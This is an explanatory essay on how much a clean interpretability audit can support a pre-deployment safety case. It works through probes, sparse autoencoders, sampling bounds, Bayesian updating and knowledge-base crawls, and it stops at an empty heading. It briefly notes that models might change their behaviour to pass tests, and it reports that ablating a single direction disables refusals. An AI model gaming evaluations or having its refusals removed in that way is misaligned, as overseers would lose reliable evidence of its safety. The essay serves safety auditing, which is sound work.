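# What a negative mechanistic audit can establish in a pre-deployment safety case

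## What a component-level audit looks for and what a safety case asks of it

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. One proposed use is the safety audit. Before a company releases a language model, auditors search inside it for things it has learned that could do harm, and the company cites their findings when it argues that the release is safe. When the auditors find nothing, the company has to decide how much it can justifiably claim.

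In a hypothetical case, a developer about to release a general-purpose chat model worries that it has learned, from a bad web page, a dose of a children's painkiller that is ten times too high. Its auditors ask the model several thousand questions about medicines, record its internal activity as it answers, search those records for the wrong dose, and do not find it. The release file now contains the line "no dangerous dosing claims found".

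The wrong dose in this story would be a stored claim, a proposition that the model's weights lead it to represent or use as true, such as "the capital of France is Paris". The auditors carried out a component-level audit, meaning that they searched the model's components, such as neurons, attention heads and weight matrices, instead of judging the model by its answers alone. They got a negative result, also called a clean result. The value of that result depends first on where in a model a dose could be stored.

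### How a transformer recalls a fact

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

*new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output*

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Its first weight matrix responds to patterns in the vector, and its second writes new information back. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the components produce while the model processes a particular text.

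Beckmann (2026) gives an idealised example in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. The model is given the text "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head moves "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP combines the two into a single "Michael Jordan" feature. The MLP's second matrix then maps that feature to associated ones, such as "plays basketball" or "Chicago Bulls player". A later attention head moves these to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". In the simplest version, a single weight encodes the association. A model could recall a dose from a drug's name in the same way.

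*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how real models recall facts. The study used GPT-2 and GPT-J, both tiny by present standards, and tested each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". In GPT-2, disabling ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share of subject-related words readable from the subject's vector by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The paper proposes three steps: early MLPs add many associated facts to the subject's vector, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position, and attention heads there extract the one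 attribute the prompt calls for.

It is less settled where models store the facts themselves. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes years of work on reading and editing facts as strong evidence that MLPs store them. Geva and colleagues also found subject–attribute pairs in the weights of attention heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes four mechanisms whose contributions add up to one recalled answer, with some heads responding to the subject, some to the relation and some to both. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings and found the facts in the embeddings, the vectors that tokens receive before any layer has run. The MLP had learned only to select the right attribute, and the same MLP still worked when the researchers fitted embeddings for a new set of facts. An auditor who searched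 that MLP would correctly find no facts there, even though the model could recall all of them. This toy model does not settle how large models store doses, but it does mean that auditors have to justify their choice of where to look.

### Four ways of looking

Auditors have four main kinds of tool, and a null (no hit) means something different with each.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, for instance to separate true statements from false ones. A null result from a probe means the classifier's score stayed below its threshold at the layers and on the texts the auditors chose. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the standard method needs a separate probe for each proposition, so it works for propositions listed in advance but not for a falsehood nobody thought of.

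A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then label the features. A null result here means that none of the features the auditors had labelled as relevant became active on the texts they ran. The method is attractive because nobody has to name the claim beforehand, but the dictionary may have no entry for the concept, which is the more common outcome according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Features also tend to stand for concepts, whereas a claim is a proposition. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, which fits "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" equally well. Similarly, active features for a painkiller and for a large dose would fit either a recommendation or a warning.

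A causal intervention changes or blocks a component to see whether the answer changes. A null result means that altering this component did not noticeably change the answers to the prompts tested. Information can also travel around a blockage. Geva and colleagues blocked a range of layers at a time because a fact might already have been transferred in an earlier layer.

An auditor can analyze weights directly, without prompts, by translating a weight matrix into the model's vocabulary and reading off which words it links to which. A null result means that, under the chosen translation, the suspect pairing did not rank high enough in the matrices examined to make the auditor's list.

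### Not found, not active, not stored

Three statements about the wrong dose are easy to confuse. "Not found" describes the auditors' search, "not active on these inputs" describes the model's activations during the run, and "not stored" describes its weights. If the weights do not store the wrong dose, it cannot become active as a recalled fact, and the auditors will not find it unless their tool gives a false alarm. The reverse does not follow, because a probe can miss an active claim, and a stored claim can stay inactive through thousands of prompts if none contains its trigger, such as a brand name used in only one country.

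Philosophers draw the same distinction for people. Chalmers notes that someone who believes Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep. He calls such a belief dispositional, and calls a judgment that someone is making right now occurrent. In a neural network, he locates the counterpart of the first in the weights and of the second in the activations. Beckmann tentatively proposes much the same mapping, and observes that work on belief in language models has so far concentrated on the occurrent kind because that is what probes can read. Probes and SAEs therefore give evidence about what is active. To draw conclusions about what is stored, an auditor needs a reason to think that the test inputs would have activated the claim. Wording alone can prevent this. Chalmers cites evidence that models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so a search in English may not activate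 what the model stores in French.

An audit can miss a target claim by not examining it, or by examining it and failing to flag it. Coverage is the share of the relevant stored claims that the audit examines. Sensitivity is the probability that the method flags a target claim it examines. Their product is the share of target claims the audit should catch on average, so an audit with 50% coverage and 60% sensitivity would catch about 30% of them.

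Experiments by Geva and colleagues suggest how low such a figure can be, though they weren't designed to measure it. They looked at cases in which attention heads had just retrieved the correct answer, and checked whether any head's weights, when translated into vocabulary, ranked that answer among the top ten words for the subject. They found such a head in 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. Reading the attention weights directly therefore missed the answer more than half the time, even though the model had demonstrably recalled it. Some of those misses may be failures of coverage, with the fact stored in an MLP that this check did not read. Others may be failures of sensitivity, since the translation into vocabulary is only approximate. A null result looks the same in both cases and doesn't show what the audit's coverage or sensitivity was. Auditors have to measure these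 separately, for instance with planted positives, which are claims deliberately put into a model to test whether the audit catches them.

### False claims and hazardous claims

The auditors must also decide what would count as a hit. Beckmann notes in passing that recall relies on whatever associations the model formed in training, and that these can be wrong. Nothing in the recall mechanism marks a stored claim as false, so the path from a drug's name to a wrong dose looks like the path to the right one. The auditors therefore need a record from outside the model, such as the drug's approved label, and must decide which edition and patient age group to use.

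Auditors who use a truth probe still need an independent way to know what is true. Researchers train the probe on statements whose truth they already know, which Chalmers notes is feasible for a board game or an artificial mini-world but much harder for realistic subjects. Even a probe that perfectly identified what the model treats as true would label the tenfold dose true, because the fault the auditors are looking for is that the model treats it as true.

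A hazardous claim is a stored claim, usually a true one, that could help someone cause serious harm. An example is the quantity of a medicine that kills an adult, which appears in pharmacology textbooks and would pass a check against the drug label. To judge hazard, the auditor needs a threat model, which is an account of who might do the harm, by what route, and how much the model's help would add. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the safety engineering definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same sentence about a lethal dose carries a different risk in a hospital pharmacy's software than in an anonymous chat service. If the line in the developer's file rests on a comparison with drug labels, it has no bearing on hazardous claims of this sort.

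### What the safety case asks

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so a clean audit does not count as evidence of safety by default. A safety case also needs an objective about outcomes in the world, such as the paper's example of keeping the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. And it needs a scope, meaning the particular model and conditions of use that the argument covers.

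One common format divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The claim is what the developer asserts, the evidence is what somebody observed, and the argument is the reason the observation supports the claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies this format to the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. Such an "inability argument" is the closest published parallel to a negative audit, since both rest on testers looking for something and not finding it. In the painkiller case, the claim might be that the model will not lead parents to overdose their children, and the evidence is the auditors' null result. The developer must then argue that the audit covered the doses parents will ask about and that the tools would have detected a wrong one. The developer must also address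 the chance that a model with no stored dose makes one up.

Feakins and colleagues think that developers tend to leave out the argument connecting evidence to claims. They criticise the hacking template for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence. They also object more broadly that safety cases for AI present a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. Aircraft, they write, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are one step among many. This objection is strongest when a clean audit is the only evidence, and weaker when the audit supports other records, such as those of how the developer screened medical text before training.

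There is still a case for internal evidence. Buhl and colleagues expect that future models may change their behaviour to pass tests. Good answers would then prove less, and safety cases may have to rely more on how a model works inside, which they say even developers do not yet understand well enough. According to *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), professional standards require auditors to connect each conclusion to sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a readable output from an interpretability tool needs validation before it qualifies.

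How much validation depends on what the developer wants to say. A clean audit could go into a safety case in support of any of these claims, from weak to strong:

1. "This listed claim was not detected."
2. "Claims of this kind are rare."
3. "No such claim is stored."

A finding of "not detected" is little more than a description of the auditors' work. It is true if they ran the search and kept honest records, no matter how sensitive the tool is. It becomes informative once somebody has shown that the tool catches wrong doses when they are present, and even then it applies only to one dose of one drug.

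To claim that wrong doses are rare, the developer has to define a population, such as every dosing statement about the thousand most prescribed medicines, sample from it fairly, and correct for the method's sensitivity. Rare errors can still be numerous in a large store. A few hundred checks could all come back clean even if a million stored facts included thousands of errors. For many products, a claim of rarity would still be the most useful of the three, because an error rate can be used to estimate harm.

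To conclude that "no such claim is stored", an audit needs full coverage and a sensitivity of practically 100%, including for claims that nobody thought to list. Current evidence falls far short of that. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, accepts that interpretability studies have traced refusals in some models to particular directions or layers, but denies that such findings certify a model's overall safety. Chalmers also raises a difficulty of principle. A system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete list of its beliefs may be infinite. Similarly, in medicine, a model with a wrong rule for milligrams per kilogram will produce a wrong dose for every child's weight, but an auditor who looks for the individual doses may find none of them in the model's weights. Chalmers suggests limiting the list to currently active judgments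 or to propositions that meet a stated criterion. Either limit makes the task finite, but a developer who accepts it is again making a claim only about particular inputs or a particular list.

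## Sampling a million stored facts: a worked example

To claim that false facts are rare in a model, a developer needs a random sample of its facts and some probability theory. Suppose the model stores 1,000,000 facts and the auditors have a complete list of them. No real model comes with such a list, so a real audit would be harder, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. The auditors draw 3,000 facts at random, prompt the model with each one, and read its components while it answers. They compare what they read with reliable reference works and flag none of the facts as false.

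### What 3,000 clean draws rule out

Assume first that the tool flags every false fact it examines. If a share *p* of the stored facts is false, one random draw comes back clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all come back clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The zero-failure bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. For 3,000 draws the bound is just under 0.1%, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the facts are false. In a store of a million, that still allows about 1,000 false facts. The 95% describes how reliable the sampling method is. If more than 1,000 facts were false, fewer than one in twenty such samples would contain none of them. The probability that this model has fewer than 1,000 false facts also depends on what the auditors had reason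 to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Statisticians call 3/*n* the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks, where a trial is a prompt and a failure is a harmful answer. A model that passes all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited adversarial benchmark, could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts. Laboratories already have the data to publish bounds like this.

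Real tools miss things. With a sensitivity of 60%, a draw produces a flag only if the fact is false and the tool catches it, which happens with probability 0.6 × *p*. The bound of 0.1% now applies to that product, so *p* itself could be as high as 0.166%, or about 1,660 facts. (The 60% is also an estimate with its own margin of error, which would raise the figure further.)

If the developer is worried about one particular fact, such as the tenfold painkiller dose, the sample is almost useless. The dose has a 0.3% chance of being among the 3,000 facts drawn and, if drawn, a 60% chance of being flagged, so the audit has a 0.18% chance of catching it. Checking all million facts would still leave a 40% chance of missing it.

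| Facts checked | Sensitivity | False facts that a clean result still allows (95% confidence) | Chance of catching one particular false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | about 16,600 | 0.018% |
| 3,000 | 100% | about 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 60% | about 1,660 | 0.18% |
| 30,000 | 60% | about 165 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 3 | 60% |

The census figure of three in the last row assumes that the tool misses each false fact independently of the others. The chance of missing four would then be 0.4 to the fourth power, or 2.6%. But if the tool cannot read numerical facts at all, a clean census is compatible with any number of wrong doses.

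Sampling is much better at detecting common errors. If 1% of the stored facts were false, 3,000 draws with a tool of 60% sensitivity would miss them all only about once in 70 million attempts. Kaur disputes the view that clean benchmarks are close to worthless, and calculates that 520 clean prompts shift the odds more than a single harmful answer would when testers are asking whether a model's harm rate is 1% or half that. If the higher rate is instead one in a thousand, the harmful answer is the stronger evidence, and a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

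### From a clean result to a probability

A safety case often needs a probability that the model stores a certain claim. Auditors can calculate one with Bayes' rule, but not with the zero-failure bound. To use Bayes' rule, they must be able to state how likely they thought it was, before the audit, that the model stored the claim, and how likely the audit was to detect the claim if the model did store it. This detection probability, *d*, is coverage multiplied by sensitivity.

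Take a second audit, this time a dedicated search for the tenfold dose. From what they know of the training data, the auditors put the chance that the model stores it at 10%. Their search has a 60% chance of examining the relevant claim and an 80% chance of flagging it if it does, so *d* = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. They find nothing. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the updated probability is

*prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior)] = 0.052 / 0.952 ≈ 5.5%*

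The clean result roughly halves the probability. A prior of 1% would have dropped to about 0.5%, so a developer with good records of how it screened its medical text starts and ends with a lower probability. The random sample of 3,000 facts, with a *d* of 0.0018, would have moved the 10% prior only to 9.98%.

False alarms also weaken a clean result. If the tool raises an alarm on 10% of models that do not store the dose, the chance that a model with a clean result does store it rises from 5.5% to 6.0%. Kaur divides the chance of a clean result from an unsafe model by the chance of one from a safe model. If a procedure raises an alarm on 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, this ratio is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence of safety. To estimate the chance of a clean result from an unsafe model, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the fault. According to Kaur,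 laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure catches them.

The required *d* depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur uses the standard decision rule, which allows release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from a harmful release. If the loss from a harmful release is a hundred times as large, the odds must be at most 1 to 100. With a 10% prior probability that the model is unsafe, the auditors would need a detection probability of 91%, nearly double what they have.

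This arithmetic also largely explains when absence of evidence is evidence of absence. A failed search counts against a claim whenever the search would have been more likely to succeed had the claim been true, and it counts heavily only if success was very likely. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls a stricter version the Probabilistic View, on which a failed search counts against a claim only if the searchers had strong reason to expect a find. Brewer objects that this doesn't fit the paleosciences, where researchers appeal to missing evidence even though they seldom had high expectations of finding it. On Brewer's alternative account, such appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that link the main hypothesis to what a search should find. An auditor could similarly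 treat a weak null result as a reason to check whether the prompts activated dosing facts at all and whether the tool can read numbers. This would help in planning the next audit, but it would not raise *d* for the audit already done, and a developer who quotes the result in a release file is relying on *d*.

### Two methods that miss the same things

Auditors can try to raise *d* by adding a second method. If a probe and an SAE search each miss half of all false claims, only a quarter will escape both if the misses are independent, meaning that the SAE search is equally likely to miss a claim whether or not the probe missed it. Without independence, the auditors can't get the combined miss rate by multiplying the two rates.

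Software engineers made this mistake first. Some critical systems run two or more versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, report that in experiments this improved reliability by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that separate teams make similar errors. The other is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so a second version is more likely to fail too, even if the teams have nothing in common. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and still find clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

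The effect can be large. Suppose half of all false claims are easy to detect and half are hard, and that each of two methods misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, independently within each group. Each method misses 50% overall, so if their misses were also independent overall, 25% of false claims would escape both. In fact, 1% of the easy claims and 81% of the hard ones escape both, which averages to 41%. The whole discrepancy comes from the difference in difficulty.

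Interpretability tools have a more direct reason to fail together. A probe and an SAE both read activations, usually on the same prompts. If those prompts never activate the wrong dose, both methods will miss it, and so will any third method that reads the same activations. Auditors would gain more from a second set of prompts, or from a method that reads the weights, because these at least fail for different reasons. They can also measure how much the probe's and the SAE's misses overlap by running both on the same planted positives and counting how many both miss.

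### When nobody has the list

The example has so far assumed that the auditors have a complete list of the model's stored facts to sample from, known as a sampling frame. In practice they have to use an existing list, such as an encyclopaedic database, a set of drug labels or the questions in a benchmark, and the zero-failure bound then applies only to the claims on that list. A sample with no failures sets no limit on how many of the model's other stored claims are false, because those claims could not have been selected.

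Kaur similarly argues that a clean test on one distribution of prompts places no upper bound on the harm rate under another, unless something links the two. Kaur compared two adversarial benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from users of chat models and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.

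The bound weakens further if auditors sample whole topics instead of single facts. Suppose they check 25 facts about each of 120 drugs, for a total of 3,000. If the model learned a drug's details from one bad web page, its errors about that drug will cluster. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. A correlation of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, so the 3,000 checks count as about 880 independent ones. The bound on false facts rises from about 1,000 to roughly 3,400, although Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only a first approximation.

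#### Stratifying by hazard

In a uniform random sample, a drug dose is as likely to be checked as a birthplace, though an error in the dose could do more harm. Auditors can instead divide the facts into groups, called strata, sample each group separately, and spend most of their effort on the groups where an error would do the most harm.

Suppose 10,000 of the million facts are dosing statements. A uniform sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them, and if all 30 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, or about 950 wrong doses. If the auditors instead draw 2,000 dosing statements and 1,000 other facts and find no errors, the bound on wrong doses falls to 0.15%, or about 15, again assuming a perfect tool. The bound for the other 990,000 facts triples to 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 errors about things like birthplaces. Most developers would accept that looser bound in exchange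 for the tighter one on doses. Each bound separately has 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in both at once, a developer should replace the 3 in the formula with about 3.7.

The auditors must also measure sensitivity within each stratum, because it may be lowest in the strata that matter most. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a related problem in capability testing. In one simulation, the detection rate dropped to 0.1 above a certain level of danger, as could happen if evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. Beyond that level, estimates of the system's capability fell further and further below the truth. Averaging sensitivity over all strata would hide such a drop.

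#### Estimating what nobody has seen

If the auditors cannot list the facts, they can still sample from the model repeatedly and track how often a new one appears. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, approximates the share of probability mass not yet sampled as the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of draws.

Suppose the auditors prompt the model for facts 10,000 times, and 1,200 of the facts appear only once. The estimated chance that the next prompt produces an unseen fact is 1,200 / 10,000 = 12%. This is because 1,200 of the prompts produced a fact that none of the other 9,999 did, and the next prompt should be about as likely to do the same.

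The 12% is the total probability of drawing a fact the audit hasn't seen, whether there are a few thousand moderately rare ones or a million that each almost never come up. It also depends on how the auditors prompt. If all the prompts are in English and the model gives the wrong dose only under a French brand name, that dose has zero probability in this experiment, so the estimate doesn't count it even among the unseen facts. The method suits a product whose users ask roughly what the auditors asked, because 12% is then the share of answers that would draw on facts the audit never reached. It doesn't suit a search for claims that appear only in unusual circumstances.

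#### GPTKB, an attempt at the list

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to list the facts stored in GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. They built the list, called GPTKB, from the model's answers. They wanted to avoid what they call availability bias, in which experimenters test only topics they already had in mind.

The researchers began with one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked the model for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). The model then picked out the named entities among the objects, and each became the subject of a new request. The crawl reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. After ten steps, the researchers had asked about 5.8 million entities and received non-empty answers for 2.9 million,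 for a total of 101 million triples. The run took 27 hours, and the project cost $3,500 including trials.

A second model judged whether web search snippets supported each triple in a sample. It rated 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. If the 7% holds across the whole collection, GPTKB contains about seven million false triples. The large plausible group also shows that references for obscure facts are hard to find. An auditor who counted only confirmed errors would have no verdict on most of the triples.

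GPTKB comes closer to a sampling frame than any benchmark does. In a sample of its subjects, 63% had no entry in Wikidata, the largest public database of this kind, so an audit based on Wikidata would have missed them. But some may not exist. The web search could not verify 17% of the subjects, and the model had made up series of fictional characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". GPTKB does not separate triples the model invents while answering from claims it has stored. The prompt also gave the model guidance on how many triples to return, and the results cluster at 10 and 50 triples per entity, which probably reflects the guidance more than what the model stores.

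The list is also incomplete by an unknown amount. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the crawl as a single English-only run from one seed, artificially capped at ten steps. The model ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, so the crawl doesn't show how often each fact would recur if the model were asked repeatedly. A Good–Turing estimate needs those frequencies. GPTKB also contains only the model's answers, so it omits anything the model stores but refuses to output, which could include many of the hazardous claims an auditor is looking for.

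Later versions have not removed these problems. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 million triples from the larger GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of those triples was significantly lower than earlier benchmarks had suggested, and that inconsistency, ambiguity and hallucination were major issues. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which matches names to entities during the crawl, has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. The versions were built in different ways and differ so much in size that it is hard to treat any one of them as the contents of a model. An auditor could still sample triples from such a list and inspect the model's components for each one, provided the safety case named the list and made no claim beyond it.

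### Why testing runs out before the risk does

Once the auditors have a sampling frame, they must choose a sample size, and many testers choose one that is too small. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester sets a safety threshold, assumes the model's true rate is at or above it, and may declare the capability absent only if the data reject that assumption. They applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims attached to them. For instance, 100 clean trials give a bound of about 3%, but a tester would need 299 to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

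*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets a similar requirement for studies that measure how much a model helps people do harm. If such a study finds no significant effect, the researchers should also use an equivalence test to show that any effect lies within limits they fixed in advance. The paper calls for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

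A strict plan can also fail a good model. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the auditors pass a model only if a sample of 3,000 contains no errors. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the threshold, would pass just 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time. To be fairer, the auditors can allow a few errors and take a larger sample, or test sequentially. In the sequential probability ratio test, they recalculate after every trial how much better the data fit an acceptable rate than an unacceptable one, and stop once the ratio crosses a limit fixed beforehand. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

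A saving of 40% helps at a threshold of one in a thousand. It makes little difference at the rates that safety engineers demand for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini begin from a standard in civil aviation, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, and ask what failure-free testing can contribute. They assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and that the observer starts with no knowledge of it. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then

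*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

If *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half. To have even odds of another billion hours without failure, we must first observe a billion hours without failure, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years.

They give a matching formula for separate trials: after *n* successes in *n* trials, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Applied repeatedly after 3,000 clean random checks, the formula gives even odds that the next 3,000 will all be clean, but only a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. A popular chat service could quickly receive a million medical questions.

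An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach a strong conclusion, but the tests then add little to it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million from the start. Littlewood and Strigini look for evidence that could justify such a belief and find each kind insufficient. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the expected probability of success on the next project is 11/12. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, though not dramatically. This limits what anyone can demonstrate about a system before it has been in use, but Littlewood and Strigini do not conclude that very reliable software is impossible. They cite the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes'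 downtime per year until a large outage in 1990.

The example objective from Buhl and colleagues, below one in ten million a year, is in the same range. No sample of stored facts could support it alone. This is part of the appeal of looking inside a model. If auditors could show that no component can produce a certain kind of answer, they would not have to rely on never having observed one.

### One witness or every candidate

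The effort such a demonstration takes depends on the logical form of the claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effort in seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters.

The basic experiment uses two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and the same words with another country. It runs the model on both, then runs it on the first prompt again, replacing the outputs of a chosen set of attention heads at the last token with their outputs from the second prompt. The swap succeeds if the model prefers the second country's capital. A set of heads "suffices" if swaps succeed more than 90% of the time.

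To show that some set of three heads suffices, the researchers need only one set that works, which they call a witness. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they certified a witness for capitals with 100 interventions, at a 5% risk of error. The number of interventions needed depended on how early the search proposed the witness and how far the witness's success rate exceeded 90%. The number of other sets hardly mattered, even in the largest searches, where there were up to 10^26.

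Showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. The same model has 336 attention heads, and ruling them all out individually took 800 interventions. Ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148. Across the models, single heads took about 1,000 interventions and pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. The 336-head model would have more than six million sets of three to test next.

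Two failed swaps are enough to rule out a pair. If the pair did suffice, a swap would fail less than one time in ten, so two failures in a row would have a probability below 1%. The researchers don't have to tighten the test because they run it on thousands of pairs. Their overall claim, that no pair suffices, is wrong only if some particular pair does suffice. To make the claim anyway, they would have to rule out that pair by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The total number of interventions therefore depends only on how many candidates there are and how close any of them lie to the threshold, since the number needed for a pair grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold.

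The claim that a clean component-level audit supports, that no component stores a wrong dose, is of this second, universal kind. One component that does would refute it, but supporting it requires testing every candidate. The 90% threshold also makes He and colleagues' version much easier to test than an auditor's. In GPT-2 small, the best pair of heads carried the answer in 46.6% of swaps, so the test correctly classes it as insufficient. An auditor looking for a rarely triggered claim would want to rule out components that matter in even one of a thousand prompts. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 clean trials per candidate, or about 170 million for the pairs in the small Qwen model.

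The rule of three is a special case of the paper's general result. He and colleagues prove that certifying a claim takes on average at least ln(1/*α*)/*D* trials, where *α* is the accepted risk of error and *D* is the information distance, a measure of how well one trial separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. With *α* at 5%, the numerator is about 3. If a store has no false facts, its distance from one with a share *p* of false facts is about *p* per random draw, so the minimum is about 3/*p* draws. For the claim that the share is exactly zero, *D* is zero, because shares arbitrarily close to zero would falsify it, and more trials do not help. *D* is also zero when two different mechanisms give identical results in every experiment the auditors can run.

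These certificates also cover only the candidates on the list and the kind of prompts used. He and colleagues tested attention heads at the last token, on three tasks, with prompts built from templates. They did not clear the MLP layers, although much of the evidence on factual recall points there. A head that is inactive on a question about capitals may also be active on one about medicines. Access to all the weights does not remove the restriction on prompts, since nobody can run every prompt.

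Listing every candidate is even harder for directions in the residual stream. In five of the models, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction stops refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests, using at most 200 trials per certificate. To certify that no direction has this effect, they would have to rule out infinitely many candidates, but their method for universal claims requires a finite list. Although an SAE's dictionary would supply one, the certificate would not cover concepts missing from the dictionary.

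## Claude 3 Sonnet's feature dictionary and the London boroughs it missed

An auditor who searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary needs to know how complete it is. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gives a rough answer for Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized Anthropic model then in commercial use. The researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

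### Training the dictionary

Researchers who use SAEs assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. They also assume that the model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by using nearly perpendicular directions. Any one piece of text involves only a few of these concepts, and the SAE is meant to identify them.

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector *x* and computes one number for each feature, with negative results set to zero:

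*fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)*

The second, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by multiplying each feature's direction *dᵢ* by its number and adding up the results, plus a constant. These directions are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights of both layers to reduce a loss, averaged over a large body of text:

*loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|*

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features. *λ* sets the balance between them. After training, each feature is labelled, usually by a language model that reads the texts on which the feature is most active and describes what they have in common.

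Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Many features in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Searching it for something dangerous

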